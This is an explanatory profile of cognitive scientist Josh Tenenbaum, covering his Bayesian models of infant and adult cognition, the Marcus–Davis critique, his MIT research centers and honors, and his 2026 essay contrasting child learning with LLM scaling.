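Tenenbaum became interested in babies largely through Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard. She had shown that infants two to three months old have some understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. The two taught a class together at Harvard in 2008, and Spelke convinced Tenenbaum that a model of human intelligence has to include what very young children know about objects and people.

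One result was a study of how babies work out what others want. According to the McGovern Institute's *How badly do you want something* (2017), Spelke and Tenenbaum directed the research in Spelke's lab. Shari Liu, a Harvard graduate student, was the lead author, and Tomer Ullman was by then a postdoc.

The model assumes that people expect others to weigh rewards against costs. If *R* is the reward of reaching a goal and *C* is the cost of the action, the usefulness, or utility, of the action is

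*U* = *R* − *C*

An observer can infer someone's rewards from their actions. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether babies do this. In the first experiment, 24 babies watched a cartoon character jump a low wall to reach one friend but refuse to jump a medium one. For another friend, the character jumped the medium wall but refused to jump a high one.

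Suppose jumping the three walls takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. If the character jumps whenever the reward exceeds the effort, the first friend must be worth between 1 and 2 units, and the second between 2 and 3. The character made one jump and refused one for each friend, so an observer has to compare the effort, rather than count the jumps, to infer which friend it prefers.

The babies then saw the character between the two friends on level ground. They looked for an average of 28 seconds when it went to the less valued friend, and 22 seconds when it went to the more valued one. Babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so this suggests they expected the character to choose the friend it had worked harder to reach.

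Liu and colleagues then tried to rule out simpler explanations. The second experiment replaced the walls with ramps of different steepness, so the babies could not rely on the distance or speed of travel. The third used gaps of different widths, so the harder jump was no higher than the easier one. The babies again looked longer at the less valued choice (31 seconds versus 27 with ramps, and 23 versus 17 with gaps).

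None of the three experiments is conclusive alone, since the effects were moderate and the *p*-values were between 0.015 and 0.019, but their results agree, and the team had fixed the sample sizes and analysis in advance. Together they are good evidence that ten-month-olds connect effort with preference. They don't show that babies calculate *R* − *C*, because the babies only had to know which friend the character valued more. It is also unclear whether babies think of the cost as effort or physical force, and whether they learn to connect it with value or start out with the connection.

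### Are the models too easy to fit?

The best-known criticism of this kind of research is *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013), by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University. They argued that researchers tended to report tasks on which people match the models, and to choose priors and other settings that produced a good fit.

They first tested the block-tower model on a balance beam with weights on both sides, where the same physics applies. For a wide range of cases, the model predicted that people would always know which way the beam would tip. But children and many adults make mistakes, often by counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot.

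Marcus and Davis also reexamined a 2006 study in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that everyday predictions follow optimal statistical principles. In one question, people guessed the length of a poem from the position of a friend's favorite line. The model combined the lengths of real poems with the assumption that each line of a poem with *L* lines has the same chance, 1/*L*, of being the favorite, as in the size principle. But Marcus and Davis found that most passages in a collection of favorites came from the beginning or end of a poem. Building this into the model gave very different predictions.

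Marcus and Davis's third example concerned the rule that turns probabilities into choices. In it, a speaker wants to pick out a blue circle from three objects, two of which are blue and only one of which is a circle. A model by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman assumed that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are, so the speaker would say "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. A speaker who always chose the most specific word would say "circle" every time. Marcus and Davis showed that switching to this second rule made the model fit much worse, and argued that the rule was at least as reasonable as the first.

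Tenenbaum and five colleagues wrote *Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015), a short reply to critics. According to Marcus and Davis's *Still searching for principles*, the reply pointed out that the research on communication had used the same choice rule throughout, and it cited further studies that the critics had left out. It also distinguished "an optimal analysis" from "the optimal analysis", meaning that a model can be optimal under its own assumptions without being the only reasonable one.

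Marcus and Davis accepted the point about communication, but replied that models in other areas used different rules, with no general principle for choosing among them. For one infant study by Tenenbaum and others, they counted 43 equally plausible hypotheses the babies might have considered, while the original model had four. They calculated that these allowed more than 7,500 different Bayesian models.

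The criticism is convincing where researchers claim that people reason optimally. A good fit to the poem question is weak evidence for that claim if an equally reasonable prior fits poorly. Some of the 2006 study's defenders had already narrowed the claim. Griffiths and colleagues (2012) wrote that Bayesian models are a way of generating hypotheses to test, and that researchers only rarely use them to argue that people are optimal. That position is easier to defend, but no single result could refute the whole approach, so the evidence has to come from individual models.

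This is less of a problem for the block-tower model than for the poem model, because Battaglia and colleagues reused settings across tasks and did not need people's judgments to be accurate. People's mistakes with the balance beam still show that the model is not a complete theory of physical reasoning. Battaglia and colleagues suggested that people use rules of thumb when a simulation would take too much time or precision. This might explain the mistakes, but only if the theory can predict when people will use rules of thumb instead of simulating.

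### Other collaborators and recent work

In 2024, Griffiths, Tenenbaum and the cognitive scientist Nick Chater published a textbook, *Bayesian Models of Cognition*. In the Cognitive Science Society's *Josh Tenenbaum Receives MacArthur Award*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik credits Tenenbaum with combining statistical learning and structured background knowledge, which most earlier research had treated as alternatives. Kemp's hierarchical models and Goodman's work on probabilistic programs were important to that combination.

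Laura Schulz, who studies how children learn, is one of Tenenbaum's closest colleagues at MIT. She helped Kemp improve his models and experiments on causal learning, and studied with Tenenbaum and others whether children expect people to weigh costs against rewards.

Rebecca Saxe studies how people think about other minds. Saxe and Tenenbaum worked with Chris Baker, a member of the group, to develop models of "inverse planning", which infer beliefs and desires from actions. The infant study uses the same approach. Wikipedia lists Saxe as Tenenbaum's doctoral student, but this is doubtful because he called her a colleague in his 2019 interview with The Tech and did not mention having been her advisor.

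Models of this kind are difficult to program because they often contain one mind reasoning about another. To predict what a speaker will say, a model may have to simulate a listener guessing what the speaker means. Ten possibilities at each of three levels produce 1,000 combinations to consider. Researchers at MIT have developed a programming language called memo for writing such models. The MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence's *Recent news from SQI* (2026) reports that memo can shorten programs by up to two-thirds and make some models 3,000 times faster, and that research groups around the world already use it.

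## What has Tenenbaum led, what honors followed, and what is the position on AI?

Tenenbaum is the Whitehead Professor of Computational Cognitive Science at MIT, according to the British Academy's *Dr Joshua Tenenbaum FBA*. He is also director of science at the Quest for Intelligence, an MIT initiative that studies human and machine intelligence together. Before that, he helped start the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) and led part of its research.

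### The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines

CBMM grew out of a challenge from Rafael Reif, then MIT's provost, who asked the faculty for new ideas. Tenenbaum and Tomaso Poggio, another professor in BCS, proposed a program that would combine their department's research with that of MIT's computer scientists. MIT launched it in 2011 as the Intelligence Initiative.

In September 2013, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would fund CBMM as a national research center, with an initial $25 million over five years. Poggio headed the center. According to MIT News' *Artificial-intelligence research revives its old ambitions*, 10 of the first 20 faculty members came from MIT and five from Harvard. They planned to study how vision, language and movement work together, which brain circuits support intelligence, how it develops in children, and how people understand each other.

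Tenenbaum's exact role at CBMM is unclear. MIT CSAIL lists him as a "thrust leader" in the center, and his CBMM profile lists him as a "Research Module Co-Leader", but neither specifies the thrust or the module. Child development would fit his work well, but that is a guess.

CBMM's NSF funding ended on August 31, 2025, after about 12 years. According to the MIT Quest for Intelligence, CBMM's summer course in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, continues with money from donors, and many CBMM researchers also work with the Quest.

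### The Quest for Intelligence

MIT launched the Quest, now called the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence, in early 2018. Later that year, Tenenbaum became a scientific director of the Core, the part of the Quest that does basic research on intelligence. The Quest now lists him as director of science. Wikipedia calls him the head of the Quest, which is probably wrong. James DiCarlo wrote the Quest's report to MIT's president for the year to June 2023, and the person in charge usually writes such reports.

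In November 2022, Tenenbaum, Laura Schulz and Rebecca Saxe introduced a Quest project on how children learn. Its goals include identifying the common sense that babies start with, reproducing how they learn until they are 18 months old, and eventually building robots that can adapt to new situations.

Vikash Mansinghka, a research scientist at MIT, led a related effort in a competition run by DARPA, a US defense research agency, to build machines with the common sense of an infant. The MIT team combined a neural network with Bayesian inverse planning. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in 2025 that the team's program succeeded on 98% of a series of tasks based on infant development. Tenenbaum described such results as "very simple first steps".

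### Honors

Tenenbaum's first three major honors were for early-career work. The Society for Mathematical Psychology's *Awards* and the Society of Experimental Psychologists' *Early Investigator Award* list him as a winner and explain what each prize is for, but include no individual citations. The third honor, from the American Psychological Association, is harder to document. A World Science Festival profile dates it to 2008, and LittleSis' *People in Common Orgs*, a weaker source, lists its area as cognition and human learning.

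Tenenbaum was one of two winners of the National Academy of Sciences' Troland Research Award in 2011, and the prize was $50,000, according to MIT News. The award does not make the winner a member of the academy. The MacArthur Fellowship was worth much more, and winners can spend the money as they like. In MIT News' *Josh Tenenbaum receives 2019 MacArthur Fellowship*, he said he would put the money towards creative student projects that are hard to fund, work with MIT colleagues, and efforts to involve more people from under-represented minorities in research.

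The Society of Experimental Psychologists' *2016 Awards* and the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Joshua B. Tenenbaum* both credit Tenenbaum with bringing probabilistic models into the study of the mind. R&D Magazine praised his willingness to work with experts in other fields, according to MIT News' *Josh Tenenbaum named Innovator of the Year by R&D Magazine*.

| Year | Honor | Awarding body | Stated reason |
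|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | New Investigator Award (now the William K. Estes Early Career Award) | Society for Mathematical Psychology | Exceptional early-career research in mathematical psychology |
| 2007 | Early Investigator Award | Society of Experimental Psychologists | Significant early-career contributions to experimental psychology |
| 2008 | Distinguished Scientific Award for Early Career Contribution to Psychology | American Psychological Association | Work on cognition and human learning |
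| 2011 | Troland Research Award | National Academy of Sciences | A new Bayesian model of human learning, and experiments based on it |
| 2016 | Howard Crosby Warren Medal | Society of Experimental Psychologists | Contributions to understanding how knowledge develops and how people reason |
| 2018 | Innovator of the Year | R&D Magazine | Research on human intelligence and its use in building machines |
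| 2019 | MacArthur Fellowship ($625,000 over five years) | MacArthur Foundation | Combining computational models with experiments, and bringing AI closer to human thinking |
| 2020 | Member | American Academy of Arts & Sciences | Helping to create the Bayesian school of thought in cognitive science |
| 2026 | International Fellow | British Academy | No citation; elected in psychology |

### Growing up or scaling up

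Tenenbaum has argued for years that AI researchers should learn from children. At the Quest's launch event in March 2018, he gave a talk called "Scaling AI the Human Way", about modeling young children's learning with probabilistic programs. In an interview with the journalist Martin Ford for a book published that year, he said that putting the mind of a one-and-a-half-year-old into existing robots would be "incredibly useful as a technology".

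Tenenbaum reportedly predicted in 2018 that a machine that learns like a child was almost certainly more than ten years away, and probably more than twenty. The original source of the prediction is unclear, so it deserves less weight than his interviews and essays. The first ten years have not yet passed, and the prediction was about how a machine learns, so an AI system that outperforms experts would not necessarily contradict it.

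In 2023 he became a senior fellow of AI2050, a program of the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. AI2050's *Community Perspective* is an interview in which he contrasted the "scaling up" of current AI with the "growing up" of a child:

| | Scaling up | Growing up |
|---|---|---|
| Where does intelligence come from? | It emerges at the end, after a simple learning method has processed enough data | Babies have some from the start, and it helps them learn |
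| How does the learner handle new situations? | By their similarity to the training data | By using a model of how the world works |
| How does language relate to thinking? | Thinking comes from training on language | Language builds on thinking that was already there |

To illustrate learning from a model, he pointed to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists had little data on the new disease, but could still make reasonable guesses by modeling how it might spread through the air or by touch.

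At an MIT symposium in 2024, Tenenbaum asked the audience to imagine a machine that "starts like a baby and learns like a child". He also showed them a distorted image of the word "uncertainty", which they read easily. An AI system had read it as "CAPTCHA", the name for this kind of test, and reported high certainty.

### What the 2026 essay argues

Tenenbaum's *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a fuller version of the argument. The essay appeared in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, and grew out of a lecture he gave in August 2025.

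He starts with the uneven abilities of LLMs. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard mathematics contest for American high school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

His explanation is that being good with language is different from being good at thinking. Even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, can predict activity in the brain's language areas and how long people take to read a surprising sentence. But such models do much worse when a task combines language with reasoning about causes, the physical world or other people. The neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko has found that the brain's language areas show little activity when people solve a Sudoku or read computer code. This is good evidence that people can think without their language system, but weaker evidence about what an LLM can learn, because an artificial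 network doesn't have to divide up the work as a brain does.

Tenenbaum would start instead with a system that models the world, predicts what its actions will do and chooses among them. This extends the reward-minus-cost rule from the infant study to actions that may fail. The expected value of an action *a* with possible outcomes *s* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ p(*s* | *a*) *R*(*s*) − *C*(*a*), with the sum running over the outcomes

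Suppose a child wants a toy worth 10 units from a high shelf. Stretching for it takes 1 unit of effort and works 20% of the time, so its expected value is 2 − 1 = 1. Fetching a stool takes 3 units and works 90% of the time, so its expected value is 9 − 3 = 6. A child who understands shelves and stools can roughly work this out without having tried either method. Tenenbaum thinks all animals' brains do something similar, and points out that mice do this without language and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours.

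He writes such models as probabilistic programs. His main example is the block-tower model, which doesn't need to be trained on which towers fall. He contrasts it with a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which LLMs that could also process images could name the blocks' colors but struggled to match people's judgments about whether a stack was stable.

This comparison shows which system is more like people, not which is better at physics. People often misjudged the towers, so an AI system that judged them perfectly would also look unlike people.

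### Combining LLMs with probabilistic programs

Tenenbaum does not want to discard LLMs. He and his colleagues use them to translate ordinary language into probabilistic programs, which then do the reasoning. Lio Wong, a researcher who developed the idea, calls this approach "rational meaning construction".

In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. An LLM translated each description into code for a simulation. The results, averaged over a few translations and a few simulations of each, predicted people's judgments almost as well as the earlier model had predicted the judgments of people who saw pictures. Tenenbaum argues that the LLM can be much smaller than the leading models because it only has to translate.

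One weakness is that cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code for these models of the world, and nobody writes the code in a child's head. Tyler Brooke-Wilson, who did his doctorate at MIT, proposed that people instead build a small model for each new situation from pieces of old ones. The group's prototype of this "model synthesis architecture" answers questions about sports matches, such as how strong an athlete called Sam is, given the results of several races. It works as follows:

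1. Translate the results and the question into short pieces of code.
2. Use an LLM to recall relevant background knowledge in ordinary language. For example, athletes differ in strength, and stronger ones may try harder.
3. Turn this knowledge into a small probabilistic program.
4. Use Bayesian inference in that program to answer the question.

At each step, the LLM suggests several possibilities and the system reweights them by probability.

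The approach is most useful when someone mentions a factor that the model did not include. Suppose Sam loses a one-on-one race to Val. Each is equally likely to be strong, with a speed of 2, or weak, with a speed of 1. The faster athlete wins, and a coin toss settles ties. After the loss, the probability that Sam is strong falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If we then learn that a stomach virus halved Sam's speed, the probability rises to 0.43, because the illness helps explain the loss.

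The group asked people to invent complications like this, then asked others to judge the athletes' strength given the new information. The prototype's answers were much closer to people's than those of an LLM reasoning in ordinary language. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary, and the tests cover a narrow kind of problem. He also leaves open whether the brain works this way.

### How strong is the argument?

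The claim that LLMs do not learn as children do is well supported, and it does not depend on how capable LLMs become. Tenenbaum estimates that an LLM trains on hundreds of human lifetimes of data, whereas children talk quite well by age three or four. The comparison is a little unfair to LLMs, because their training has to do some of the work that evolution did for the child's brain before birth, but the two still clearly develop in different ways.

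His doubts about what LLMs can achieve look weaker. In the essay, he wrote that scaled-up models "generalize only weakly and unpredictably" beyond their training data. But his own examples show rapid progress. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high school students on the AIME, though it couldn't play tic-tac-toe. GPT-5.2 reached its perfect score a year later. Its poor result on the contest for younger children is now a year old and may no longer hold for newer models. Failures like these are weak evidence about what further scaling can achieve, because they show only what a model could not do at the time.

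Controlling a body is closer to the abilities that Tenenbaum thinks come before language. TiPToP, a system from another MIT group, lets people direct a robot with plain instructions such as "wipe the table". The MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence reported in June 2026 that the system builds a model of the scene and plans its movements before acting, instead of learning from thousands of hours of robot demonstrations. This fits Tenenbaum's view that a model of the world reduces the need for training data, but it doesn't show that scaling would fail at the same tasks.

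The best argument for scaling is that it has produced systems that work across many subjects, without anyone writing a model of each one. Tenenbaum's alternative still consists mostly of small prototypes after 25 years of research, and these depend on LLMs, so they benefit from scaling too. Tenenbaum accepts much of this. He calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars", and admits that his own approach is "not nearly as far along".

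But companies have spent far more on scaling, so the gap in results does not show that his approach would fail with similar support. The essay makes a good case for funding larger experiments, but a weaker one that AI needs this approach to become more capable. Tenenbaum mostly makes the narrower argument that it is a better way to understand the mind and build machines that think like people.

### Safety, jobs and ethics

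In his essay and his AI2050 interview, Tenenbaum says little about the risks of AI and nothing about its effect on jobs. The British Academy describes his research as a foundation for AI that is more "understandable, safe and pro-human", but does not explain how it would make AI safer.

In a talk on the Quest's child-development project, a speaker who appears to be Tenenbaum called children the only known learning system that "reliably, reproducibly, safely" grows into full human intelligence. The speaker thought copying this process could be the most promising way to build general AI, though perhaps not the only one, according to the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *Developing Intelligence Mission*. The speaker seems to link childlike learning with safety but gives no argument for the link here.

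Tenenbaum has said more about the benefits he hopes for. In the essay, he suggests that understanding how the mind works could improve education, the treatment of mental illness, and the diagnosis of developmental disabilities. He wants AI systems to be "thought partners" that make people smarter and better off. He told AI2050 that building AI that thinks like humans is a separate goal from building "synthetic humans", much as understanding how birds fly lets engineers build planes instead of big birds.
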